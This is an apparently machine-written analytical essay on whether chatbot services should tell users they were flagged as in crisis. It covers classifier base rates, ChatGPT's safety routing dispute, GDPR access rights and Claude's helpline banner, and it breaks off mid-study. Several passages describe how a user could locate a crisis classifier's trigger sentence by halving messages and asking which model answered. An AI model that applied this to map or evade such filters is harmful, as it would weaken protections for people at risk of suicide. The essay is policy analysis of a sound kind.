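# Ways of telling chatbot users that they have been classified as in crisis, between silence and formal notice

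## What a crisis flag is, and what a user could be told about it

A crisis flag is a mark that a chatbot service's software attaches to a message, conversation or account when it classifies the text as showing signs of suicide risk, self-harm or acute distress. The flag records this crisis classification, whether or not anyone is told about it. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use these classifications to decide when to show a helpline number, when to pass a conversation to a more cautious model and, in some products, when to alert someone else.

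How much of this the user should be told is an open question. A company can say nothing, send a formal notice, or do something in between, such as answering truthfully when a user asks but never bringing it up first.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) uses "crisis" for acute, time-sensitive states of severe distress or elevated risk. It distinguishes these from diagnoses of mental illness, which rest on patterns of symptoms over time. Even a correct flag therefore concerns what a user has just written and the danger they may be in now, and does not show what condition they have.

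### From a message to a consequence

Suppose a user types that they don't want to wake up tomorrow. A classifier, a program that has learned to sort text from examples labelled by people, gives the sentence a score, typically between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold the provider has set, the system records a flag, which triggers whatever action the provider has attached to it.

When a provider sets the threshold for a flag, it chooses between missing more people in danger and flagging more people who are fine. A lower threshold flags more of both groups. OpenAI says in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, it has to accept some false positives, meaning flags on people who are not in crisis.

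A crisis flag can depend on several conversations rather than a score for one message. A request that looks ordinary alone can look alarming after what the same person wrote last week. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier safety-relevant conversations that a model writes in rare, high-risk situations and the company keeps for a limited time. Someone drafting a notice may therefore have no single message to point to.

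The consequences of a crisis flag range from a changed reply to contact with someone outside the conversation. In the mildest case, the chatbot tries to calm the situation, leaves out a dangerous detail or steers towards something safer. The service may show a crisis banner, an on-screen panel that offers helplines. It may also switch to a different model, which is called safety routing. Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. A member of staff may read the conversation. In the most far-reaching case, the company contacts a parent or a person the user named beforehand.

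A crisis flag does not always have the consequence it is meant to have. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert reached the parent. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, OpenAI objected that linking can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive history. Whatever the cause, a message telling those teenagers that their parents would soon be told about the conversation would have been wrong.

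### The separate facts in a notice

Silent flagging means classifying a user, and perhaps changing the service, without telling that user. Explicit notice means an unprompted statement to the user that the service classified them, as what, and with what effect. People tend to argue about these two as if disclosure were a switch, but a full notice bundles at least seven facts, and a provider can release them separately:

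- Monitoring exists. The service runs a classifier over conversations, for everybody.
- This message, or this run of messages, triggered it.
- The software reached a particular conclusion, such as "possible suicide risk".
- Something changed as a result: another model is answering, or the chatbot is withholding a detail it would otherwise give.
- Certain other people will see the flag or the conversation.
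- The provider will keep the flag for a certain time, and it may or may not affect later conversations.
- The user can contest it, by a certain route.

An intermediate design gives the user more information than silent flagging does and less than explicit notice. With a crisis banner, the user can see that something on the screen changed but is not told that they have been classified as in crisis. OpenAI has publicly announced that notes called safety summaries exist and that they expire, but the announcement does not specify how long they last or inform any particular user that there is a note about them.

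Some of these facts are riskier to disclose than others. Telling users "We run a classifier on all conversations" labels nobody, but telling a user "We concluded that you may be suicidal" labels that person, possibly wrongly, on a screen that somebody else might read. Some facts also depend on others. For example, knowing how to contest a flag is of little use to a user who doesn't know that a flag exists.

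### Stigma, gaming and autonomy

Any of these designs can go wrong in three ways, and each gives a test.

Stigma is harm from a discrediting label. Other people may apply the label (public stigma), or the person may come to accept it (self-stigma). The test is whether a design labels someone, and who sees the label. Some evidence suggests chatbot users care about this. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24, the most common reason for taking mental-health questions to a chatbot was its constant availability, and the next was feeling "less judged" than with people, according to PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health* (2026). Jon-Patrick Allem, the senior researcher on that survey of 1,500 people, thinks stigma is likely driving the use, as HealthDay reported in *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026). That is his interpretation, and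 the survey did not test any kind of notice. Still, a message that opens with a judgment about the user's state of mind would seem to take away some of the feeling of being less judged that draws people to chatbots.

Gaming means changing what one writes in order to change the classifier's output. For example, a user who learns that a certain phrase brings up a banner can drop the phrase. Concealment means withholding distress for fear of what disclosure will bring, with no particular classifier in mind. A notice could encourage gaming if it identifies the message that triggered the flag, because this teaches the user about the classifier. It could also encourage concealment if it names the people who will be alerted, because this gives the user something to fear.

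Autonomy is the user's ability to understand, choose and contest what is done to them. Silent flagging leaves users little autonomy, almost by definition. Explicit notice doesn't guarantee it either, since a user who is notified after the alert has gone out gets an explanation of the decision but no choice in it.

### How often a flag is right

In a hypothetical example, 0.1% of 1,000,000 conversations come from people in crisis. The classifier flags 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

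| Hypothetical example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are right. That is about 8%, or one in twelve, from a classifier that sounds excellent. In general, with base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

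The second term in the denominator, the false positives, outweighs the first because nearly everyone is fine, and 1% of that group is still many people. For even half the flags to be right in this example, specificity would have to rise to about 99.91%.

So a notice that reads "you are in crisis" would be false for eleven of every twelve people who received it. "An automated system reacted to something in this conversation" would be true for all of them, and "If you are having thoughts of suicide, this line is open now" makes no claim about the reader. Base rates are therefore a strong reason not to tell users they are in crisis, but hardly a reason to withhold that a filter fired or that a different model took over.

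The flag is still useful at 8%. A flagged conversation in this example is more than eighty times as likely as an average one to come from someone in crisis, which is reason enough to offer a phone number. The 100 missed people also matter for the wording, because some of them may take silence as reassurance if a service promises to tell users whenever it detects danger.

### How many users, and how many misses

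OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The hypothetical 0.1% is between the two, though OpenAI gave no figure per conversation. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the reported number when events are this rare.

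OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer share than 0.15%. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026), published in August, multiplied that share by ChatGPT's claimed 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week, and in September NPR (2026) was still relying on the data from the previous autumn. The estimate is a rough guide to scale because it combines an updated user count with an older share. It also counts only what OpenAI's system detected, so it includes false positives and leaves out the cases the system missed.

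Misses are harder to count, because somebody has to find the conversations that the classifier missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more useful attempts, using sessions from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health support chatbot. Ash has a conversational model trained to handle risk and a separate classifier for suicide risk and self-harm. The researchers used another language model to screen 20,000 random sessions from September and December 2025, and it marked 800. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, though the conversational model had still given crisis resources in 77 of them.

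Clinicians did not review the 456 sessions that the classifier caught. If all of them were real cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or about 15% of the real cases that the judge flagged. If some were false alarms, the miss rate was higher. This count leaves out any cases that both the classifier and the judge missed. To check for those, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen sessions without seeing the machine's labels. They found six real cases, all of which the judge had flagged. That is encouraging, but the confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity still runs from 54% to 100%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and results from users of a mental-health app may not apply to ChatGPT users.

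In the same 600 sessions, a real counterpart to the hypothetical table, the judge had 99.2% specificity, yet only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. Of those sessions, 1% contained real risk. If only 0.1% did, the same error rates would make roughly one flag in ten correct.

Published accuracy figures can mislead badly because they often come from test sets where crises are common. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity for a system tested on 662 conversations, three quarters of them unsafe. At a base rate of 0.1%, those rates would make fewer than one flag in a hundred correct. The measured specificity for self-harm alone was 100%, but a few hundred conversations are too few to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%. At the same base rate, about half the flags would be correct with 99.9% specificity, and about nine in ten with 99.99%.

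Chatbots also have to recognise danger themselves, without a separate classifier. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The median model met 82.5% of the weighted criteria for identifying the crisis, the best met 93.3%, and one older open model met 20.2%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every identification criterion, it still missed at least one step that the clinician had specified for getting the person to help. The users were simulated, a panel of language models did the marking, and the tested models ran under a generic instruction, probably without the banners and classifiers of the finished products.

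A disagreement in *DistressBench* bears directly on what to tell users. The clinicians agreed with each other least on identification, because the professionals who wrote the criteria had not settled whether a good reply must name the distress or can just respond in a way that shows recognition.

OpenAI's own results look better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those conversations were already known to be about self-harm, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a system notices the subject when the user never mentions it.

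Crisis detection is most consistently weak when users speak indirectly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that all five models they audited handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. In *InvisibleBench*, Madad (2025) reported crisis detection rates between 11.8% and 44.8% for four models, in scenarios that included masked signals from exhausted family carers. Those percentages deserve little weight by themselves, because the benchmark had 17 scenarios, the models date from 2025, and Madad works at a company that makes AI for carers. The Ash audit includes a more telling case, in which a user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger. When later messages used only the code, the classifier did not flag them.

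### The case for each end

The best argument for silence starts from people who have told nobody else. In August, NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had been confiding in ChatGPT for months, and neither her family nor her therapist knew how bad things were. For someone in that position, the chat may be the only place where the danger is visible, and a formal notice that a machine has classified her could make her close it. The provider can change the reply and offer a helpline without telling her about a classification that is usually wrong. Having no notice did not save Rottenberg, though, and her case can't show what a notice would have done.

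The argument for explicit notice is that a company is treating someone differently because of a guess about their state of mind, and may be sharing that guess with others. A person who doesn't know this can't correct the guess, plan around it or seek help elsewhere. High error rates strengthen the argument, because the people wrongly flagged, 9,990 of them in the hypothetical example, are the best placed to point out the mistake. A user who finds out later, from a suddenly stiff reply or a worried phone call, also has good reason to distrust whatever the service offers next.

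The arguments for silence and for notice conflict less than they appear to. The argument for silence is strongest against telling users that they have been classified as in crisis. The argument for notice rests mostly on users' need to know what changed, who else will see the flag and how to object. Designs in between can try to provide this practical information without stating the classification, but it is hard for users to object to a classification they haven't been told about.

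### Three hypothetical users

The same design can help one person and endanger another, so it is worth having some particular people in mind. All three are invented.

An oblique writer is a user who is planning suicide but never uses the word. He asks for help with a note about who should take the dog, then asks how to close a bank account quickly. A classifier will probably miss him, but if it flags him, he has the strongest motive of any user to learn which sentence triggered the flag.

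The novelist is writing a scene in which her main character takes his own life. Her messages are explicit and full of the words that classifiers detect, so she is repeatedly flagged, always falsely. The label hardly hurts her, but she wants to know why the chatbot has become so cautious about chapter nine and how to make it stop. The provider can't just take her word for it, because a person in danger could also claim to be writing a novel.

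The user with the shared device had suicidal thoughts some years ago and mentions them while asking about insomnia. She is not in crisis now. Her partner is controlling, knows her passcode and reads her phone. He could use a notice on the screen, an email or a line in the account settings as proof that she is "unstable", in an argument or in court. She also needs to know, more urgently than the other two users, whether the service will contact anyone about her, because it might contact him.

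## ChatGPT's safety routing: an answer only when the user asks

In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some ChatGPT messages to a more cautious model without announcing the switch in the conversation. The company promised that ChatGPT would name the model if users asked. This is only partial notice on request, because OpenAI did not promise that ChatGPT would also tell users whether they had been flagged.

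### The dispute of September 2025

OpenAI made its routing plan public before users noticed any switching. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 September 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer, and OpenAI's reason for using them was that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests. The post did not mention telling the user about the switch.

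Late that month, users found that ChatGPT was sending individual messages to a model they hadn't chosen. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they identified a variant labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" and apparently a second one for requests that might involve something illegal. Users found the labels themselves, and OpenAI didn't use either one in its public reply.

The most detailed of these investigations is unverified, although The Decoder reported that other users got similar results. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and technical data showing which model had answered. A plain request to condense the last reply went to the model the tester had selected. When the tester added praise and a pet name for the chatbot, the same request went to the safety variant. Lex concluded that the router reacts to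 any emotional or personal talk, and that OpenAI was implicitly labelling harmless users as potential crisis cases.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The exchanges centre on one invented persona, and a single pair of prompts can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the earlier conversation. Lex also accuses OpenAI of contradicting its post of 2 September, but the post gave acute distress only as an example. Still, the analysis makes it plausible that some of the rerouted messages contained no distress.

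Many of the complaints came from paying customers. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, described people who wanted to stay with the model they had picked, but could not turn off the switching or easily see when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". But TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users had welcomed the safety features.

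Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing the system, that it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that each switch was temporary and applied to one message. He added: "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." "Sensitive and emotional topics" covers more than acute distress, and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it was not entirely clear how sensitive a topic had to be. Turley's promise answered the charge of secrecy, but users still had to ask to find out which model was active.

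### Whether the routing and the promise still stand

OpenAI renewed the promise within a week, saying in its *Model Release Notes* entry of 3 October 2025 that ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked. The company had also updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and judged that it now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. Messages showing distress would therefore go to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model.

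OpenAI has since removed most parts of that arrangement. On 11 December it announced that it was ending automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default. In February 2026, as OpenAI (2026) had announced, the company retired two models on the same day: GPT-4o, the older model that many of the complainants wanted to keep, and GPT-5 Instant, the model that received distressed messages.

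OpenAI's May 2026 description of its distress safeguards covers training ChatGPT to recognise danger and respond more carefully, but doesn't mention switching models. As of August 2026, OpenAI's model notes had no later entry repeating, changing or withdrawing the promise. The entries from 10 August to 10 September in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* don't mention distress routing either.

It is unclear from these notes whether ChatGPT still routes distressed users to a different model in late 2026. The default model probably now handles most of these conversations, and the promise to name the model when asked has probably lapsed in practice, though no one has withdrawn it. If so, ChatGPT could keep the promise by naming the default model every time, without telling users whether a classifier had flagged them.

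### What a user learns from the model's name

Suppose that in September 2025 a user had selected GPT-4o and was chatting about work. In her tenth message, she mentioned not coping. A router, the program that selects which model answers each message, sent that message to the safety model, whose reply appeared in the same window as the others. The router chose again for her eleventh message, and GPT-4o might have answered it.

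This makes it hard for users to find out which model wrote a previous reply. The question "Which model are you?" is itself a message that gets routed. If it goes to GPT-4o, "GPT-4o" is a truthful answer, but the user wanted to know about the previous reply. The Decoder reported that prompts about the chatbot's own persona or awareness also trigger the switch. If that is right, asking about the model might itself bring in the safety model, even when GPT-4o wrote the previous reply.

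A language model also can't inspect itself to find out which model it is. It can name itself correctly if its developer trained it to do so, or if the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation include the name. The router makes its decision outside the model, so the model that takes over has no record of the switch unless the system puts one into its instructions. Turley did not explain how ChatGPT would get the right name.

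Posts on OpenAI's user forum show how such answers can fail. In *More transparency regarding AI version*, from early 2025, a user asked which version had taken over after the free limit ran out, and ChatGPT could only repeat that it was running on GPT-4. In *What models are my custom GPTs using?*, another user advised against asking, partly because whoever sets up a custom version of ChatGPT can instruct it to claim to be Claude. These are anecdotes about earlier versions, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem before Turley made his promise.

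A label drawn from the system's own record of a reply should be more dependable than a model's description of itself. ChatGPT already had such a label. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that users could see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. This works for past replies, which are usually the ones users are worried about, but it may still have left users unsure which model had answered. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described replies labelled "GPT-5 used" and couldn't tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabelled the answer.

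A user who learns the correct name of the model still doesn't learn why ChatGPT switched to it. OpenAI's distress work in October 2025 covered psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the chatbot as well as suicide and self-harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the router reacted to both, a user who learned only that GPT-5 had answered couldn't tell whether the system had classified her as suicidal or as too attached to a chatbot.

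She could ask why, but unless the router has passed on its reason, the model can only make up a plausible one, such as "your question needed more thought" or "you sounded upset."

### The argument for waiting until the user asks

The argument for notice on request is attractive. Users who want to know can ask, while those who would rather not know never have to read that a machine classified them as suicidal. Because the service tells users nothing unless they ask, people trying to get round the classifier learn little from it. If all of this is true, notice on request gives users some autonomy with almost no added stigma or gaming.

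Users ask about routing only if they already suspect it. Those who exposed it in September 2025 included people who inspected technical data and others who were attached enough to GPT-4o to notice a change of tone. Someone in crisis is less likely to do either. If, in the earlier hypothetical example of 10,890 flagged conversations, one user in five notices a change, half of those ask, and nine in ten of those who ask get a correct answer, then about 980 people, or 9%, learn that another model took over. None of them learns why. These fractions are invented, but any realistic ones would also give a small number. The number also falls as the product improves, because fewer people notice a smoother handover.

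A provider could fix part of this by telling all users, inside the app, that it sometimes switches models for sensitive topics and that they can ask about it. Because everyone would get the same message, it would not label anyone as in crisis. It would also reach users who miss a reply on X, which mostly reaches people already following the argument.

The claim that answering only on request spares people a label is stronger, since a user who never asks never sees one. But it also depends on the model's name. "GPT-5" is neutral, while "gpt-5-chat-safety" is close to being a label itself, and once the press had explained what the switch was for, users had reason to read any switch as a judgement on their state of mind. When OpenAI moved these messages to GPT-5 Instant, an ordinary model, it made the name both less stigmatising and less informative. Any model name spares the user a label only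 to the extent that nobody can work out from it why the model changed.

Notice on request is most useful to suspicious, persistent users and does very little for distressed users who trust the system. It may help a determined evader more than anyone else, because each answer concerns a single message and users can ask again after every new attempt. Suppose one sentence in a sixteen-sentence message triggers the switch. The user could send half the sentences, check which model replied, and keep halving the suspicious part, finding the sentence in four rounds because $2^4 = 16$. Lex used a small version of this method, with a pair of prompts, as a protest. The method works less well when the router also takes earlier messages into account, and it only reveals what triggers a switch, which may differ from what triggers an alert to another person.

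### What a full answer would contain

A user who asks why the chatbot changed needs an answer that draws on the system's record of the reply they are asking about. A full answer would cover the same seven facts as an explicit notice. It might begin: "An automated filter for sensitive topics reacted to your last message, so a more cautious model answered it. The filter often reacts to people who are fine. We have not contacted anyone." The model shouldn't be left to guess whether anyone was contacted, because that statement has to be true.

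The service also has to decide what to tell users who ask but have not been flagged. If it tells them "no" but tells flagged users "I can't discuss that", flagged users can infer their status from the refusal. A "no" would also falsely reassure some of the people the classifier missed, even though it is truthful. "The filter did not react, but it misses people, and this line is open if you need it" is clumsy but probably the least bad answer.

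OpenAI already interrupts users over a different kind of flag. When it began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring would look for cases where the software may have misread the user's instructions. It may then pause the conversation so the user can review what happened and decide how to continue. This flag is much easier to disclose because it concerns a possible software mistake, not the user's state of mind. Still, it suggests that a flag can technically be linked to a visible explanation.

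An answer this full differs from an explicit notice only in that the user asked for it. A provider can preserve the user's choice about how much to learn by giving the model's name first, and the reason only if the user then asks for it.

### The legal right to ask

People in the European Union can already get a kind of notice on request that doesn't depend on what information the chatbot has access to. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask an organisation whether it is processing data about them and get a copy of that data. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Users can ask for all their data, so they don't need to suspect that a flag exists.

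The right also covers inferences. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. A stored crisis flag linked to an account would almost certainly count as personal data, even if it was wrong. The table compares what a user could expect from the two ways of asking.

| Fact | "Which model is active?" | Article 15 request |
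|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exists | No | Yes, among the purposes of processing |
| The message that triggered the flag | No | Probably, if the provider stored the link |
| The classifier's conclusion | No | Yes, if stored |
| What changed as a result | The current model's name | Perhaps, depending on the records and the effect on the user |
| Who sees the flag | No | Yes |
| How long the provider keeps it | No | Yes, or the criteria for deciding |
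| How to contest it | No | Yes, including how to seek correction and complain to a regulator |

Article 15 also gives a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in the customer's position can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

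The right to this explanation is narrower than the right to a copy of the flag, because the law guarantees it only for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Sending one message to another model probably doesn't qualify, but software contacting the police on its own might well. If a member of staff reads the conversation and decides, the decision isn't purely automated, but a company can't avoid this right by adding a token human step. In *SCHUFA* (2023), another credit case, the Court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. Applying this to crisis flags is an inference from credit disputes, where the stakes and the reasons for secrecy are different.

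A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its classifier a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court required companies that make this claim to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The company can also protect other people's data and refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. The ruling is less suited to a crisis classifier, which people may want to evade, because an account of how different data would have changed the outcome is close to a list of words to avoid.

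National law can limit access further, including to protect the person who asks. Ireland, where OpenAI has a European subsidiary, restricts access to health data when disclosure would be likely to seriously harm that person's physical or mental health. A flag marked "possible suicide risk" probably counts as health data. A provider might therefore be lawfully able to withhold the flag from a user in real danger, but have to disclose it to the many users flagged by mistake. The provider would need a better judgement than the classifier's to tell the two groups apart.

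The more ordinary obstacle is time, since a company normally has one month to reply and can take two more for complex requests. It also doesn't have to keep data just to answer future requests. If the system discards a message's score after routing it, there may be nothing left to copy, and a time-limited record such as a safety summary could expire before the reply arrives. The legal route may suit someone who wants to correct a record, but it is far too slow for someone who wants to understand a conversation the same night.

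### The three users and notice on request

If the classifier misses a user who writes obliquely about a crisis and he asks which model is active, ChatGPT names the one he selected. If he is hiding a plan, this confirms that his wording avoids detection. If the router did react, he can rephrase and ask again. Notice on request adds no stigma in his case, but it gives him information that makes him more dangerous to himself. A full answer would tell him even more, though it could at least show him a helpline while he is paying attention to how the system classifies him.

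The novelist benefits somewhat, because when she notices that the chatbot has turned stiff in chapter nine, she can ask and learn that a different model is replying. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *[Bug] GPT-4o Keeps Switching to Other Models*, people complain about switches during creative writing, though nobody there has shown that safety routing was the cause. The model's name doesn't tell her that her character's despair triggered the switch, and in September 2025 she couldn't have turned the routing off. She could act on a full explanation straight away, perhaps by moving the scene to another tool, but an Article 15 reply might give her that explanation a month after her deadline.

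This design is safer for the user with the shared device than a notice on the screen. Her question about insomnia leaves no visible label, and if her partner scrolls through the chat, he finds at most a model's name. But she can't learn from that name whether the service will contact anyone. A version that gave fuller answers would create a new danger for her, because anyone holding the phone could ask. Her partner could open the app and type "Have you ever flagged this account for suicide risk?" A provider could ask for a password before answering, but he knows her passcode and may know the password too. A formal request under Article 15 has the same weakness if the reply goes to an inbox he reads.

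## Claude's crisis banner: help offered without a stated judgement

Claude's crisis banner appears without the user asking, whereas when ChatGPT routed a distressed message to another model, the user had to notice the change and ask about it. After a classifier flags a conversation with Claude, a panel with helplines opens. Anthropic doesn't present it as a conclusion about the user, who learns where to find help but has to guess why it was offered.

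### From classifier to banner

Anthropic uses the classifier to scan active conversations on Claude.ai for moments when "further resources could be beneficial". Its examples are possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, so the classifier flags such fiction by design.

The banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call and resources for the user's country. These come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines in more than 170 countries. In *Claude*, Common Sense Media's risk assessment of the product, testers saw a panel that let them call or text 988, the US crisis line, without leaving the app.

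Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the help page for the banner, also describes a newer option called a safety plan, a short document in which people write down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Koko, a mental-health non-profit, provides the tool for making one, which takes about five minutes and needs no account. Anthropic recommends making the plan in a steadier moment, and directs anyone in crisis now to a helpline or the emergency services.

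Users can dismiss the banner, and once it has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. Anthropic also promises that a user's decision about whether to use the resources has no consequences for their account, but this promise does not cover what Anthropic does with the flag.

Anthropic says the banner comes from "a separate detection system" rather than directly from Claude. Anthropic also trains Claude to suggest helplines in its own replies. Having two systems is useful when one fails, as the audit of the Ash chatbot showed. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude receives any record of the banner, so Claude may be unable to explain why it appeared if a user asks.

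Anthropic has published a post with test scores for Claude's replies. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, for example, its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. The post gives no accuracy figure for the classifier, so readers can't tell from it how many banners go to people who don't need one.

### What the user learns

The table compares the banner, as Anthropic describes it, and the help page with the seven facts in a full notice.

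| Fact | The banner | The help page |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring exists | Only by implication | Yes |
| The message that triggered the flag | A guess from the timing | No |
| The classifier's conclusion | No | Only a range of possible topics |
| What changed as a result | The banner itself | An explanation of the banner, but nothing about other effects |
| Who sees the flag or conversation | No | Not the helplines or Koko; nothing about Anthropic's staff |
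| How long the provider keeps the flag | No | No |
| How to contest it | The user can only dismiss the banner | The same |

A user who closes the banner and reads no further learns almost nothing about the flag. The help page is most useful on privacy, because people might reasonably fear that a helpline has already seen their chat. Anthropic says it doesn't send conversations to helplines or to Koko. It doesn't say there who at the company can read a flagged conversation, or whether the company would ever contact anyone itself.

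Anthropic writes on its help page that the banner may appear when "your conversation touches on topics that may be related to" distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This describes the conversation, which users can check by scrolling up, and makes no claim about the user. It is true of someone in danger, but also of a nursing student revising for an exam or a man worried about his brother. If the banner instead read "You are in crisis", then at realistic base rates it would be false for most of the people who saw it.

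Offering help without stating a judgement also fits what the classifier does. When a novelist's suicide scene triggers the banner, the classifier has worked as Anthropic intended, but the flag is a false positive if it is read as meaning that she is in crisis.

Users may still infer a judgement. Someone who admits to dark thoughts and sees a helpline number seconds later would naturally conclude "it thinks I might kill myself", however neutral the wording. The careful wording helps mainly by making other explanations believable. The banner also appears for fiction, so for an observer who knows this, seeing it on someone's screen is weaker evidence that the person is suicidal.

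That vagueness reduces the user's autonomy somewhat, because it leaves them no definite claim to dispute. Almost any conversation touches on topics that "may be related to" distress, so Anthropic can hardly be wrong.

The banner also helps people who want to avoid the classifier, since it shows them immediately that something they wrote set it off. The two-hour gap slows them down, probably by accident, because they can't tell whether a new message triggered the classifier while the banner is suppressed. Finding one trigger among sixteen sentences by repeated halving would take between two and eight hours, assuming the sentence triggers the classifier by itself and the tester can't reset the gap with a second account.

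### Whether people use the help

The evidence on whether people follow automated referrals comes mostly from outside general-purpose chatbots. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports an experiment on Koko, which then ran an app where anonymous users posted about stressful situations and other users replied. Morris co-founded Koko.

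The app randomly assigned 39,450 people who signed up in August and September 2017 to one of two versions. Software then checked each post for signs of serious, imminent harm by the user or an abuser, and three trained moderators decided the less certain cases. This process flagged 1,580 users. The app messaged them at once, asked what was troubling them and let them say if it had misclassified them. It also showed all of them a list of crisis services.

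Users in the control group then carried on as usual, while the app asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who didn't answer "very likely" got a menu of common worries, with a short factual reply to each. Someone afraid that a helpline would call the police, for example, could read that this kind of rescue happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 41% of the flagged users answered a follow-up survey, typically 11 hours later. Among them, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service lowers the shares to 20.5% and 16.1%.

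The result is promising but not very secure. Users reported their own behaviour, and most of those flagged never replied. The trial's statistical analysis plan (Jaroszewski, 2018) is dated almost eleven months after enrolment ended, so it can't rule out that the researchers chose their analysis after seeing the results, though the date doesn't show that they did.

A bigger problem in applying the trial to Claude's banner is that both groups saw the referrals, so the trial tested only the extra question and the replies to people's worries. The control group's 39.8% is the closest result for a plain list of services, but there was no group without a list to compare it with.

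Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar idea on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. Visitors can take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% of those who take it score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe scores who had not said they were very likely to get in touch. Everyone chose a reason for holding back. The control group then read general advice, while the intervention group read a message that addressed the reason they chose, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, participants could press "exit" or "helpline".

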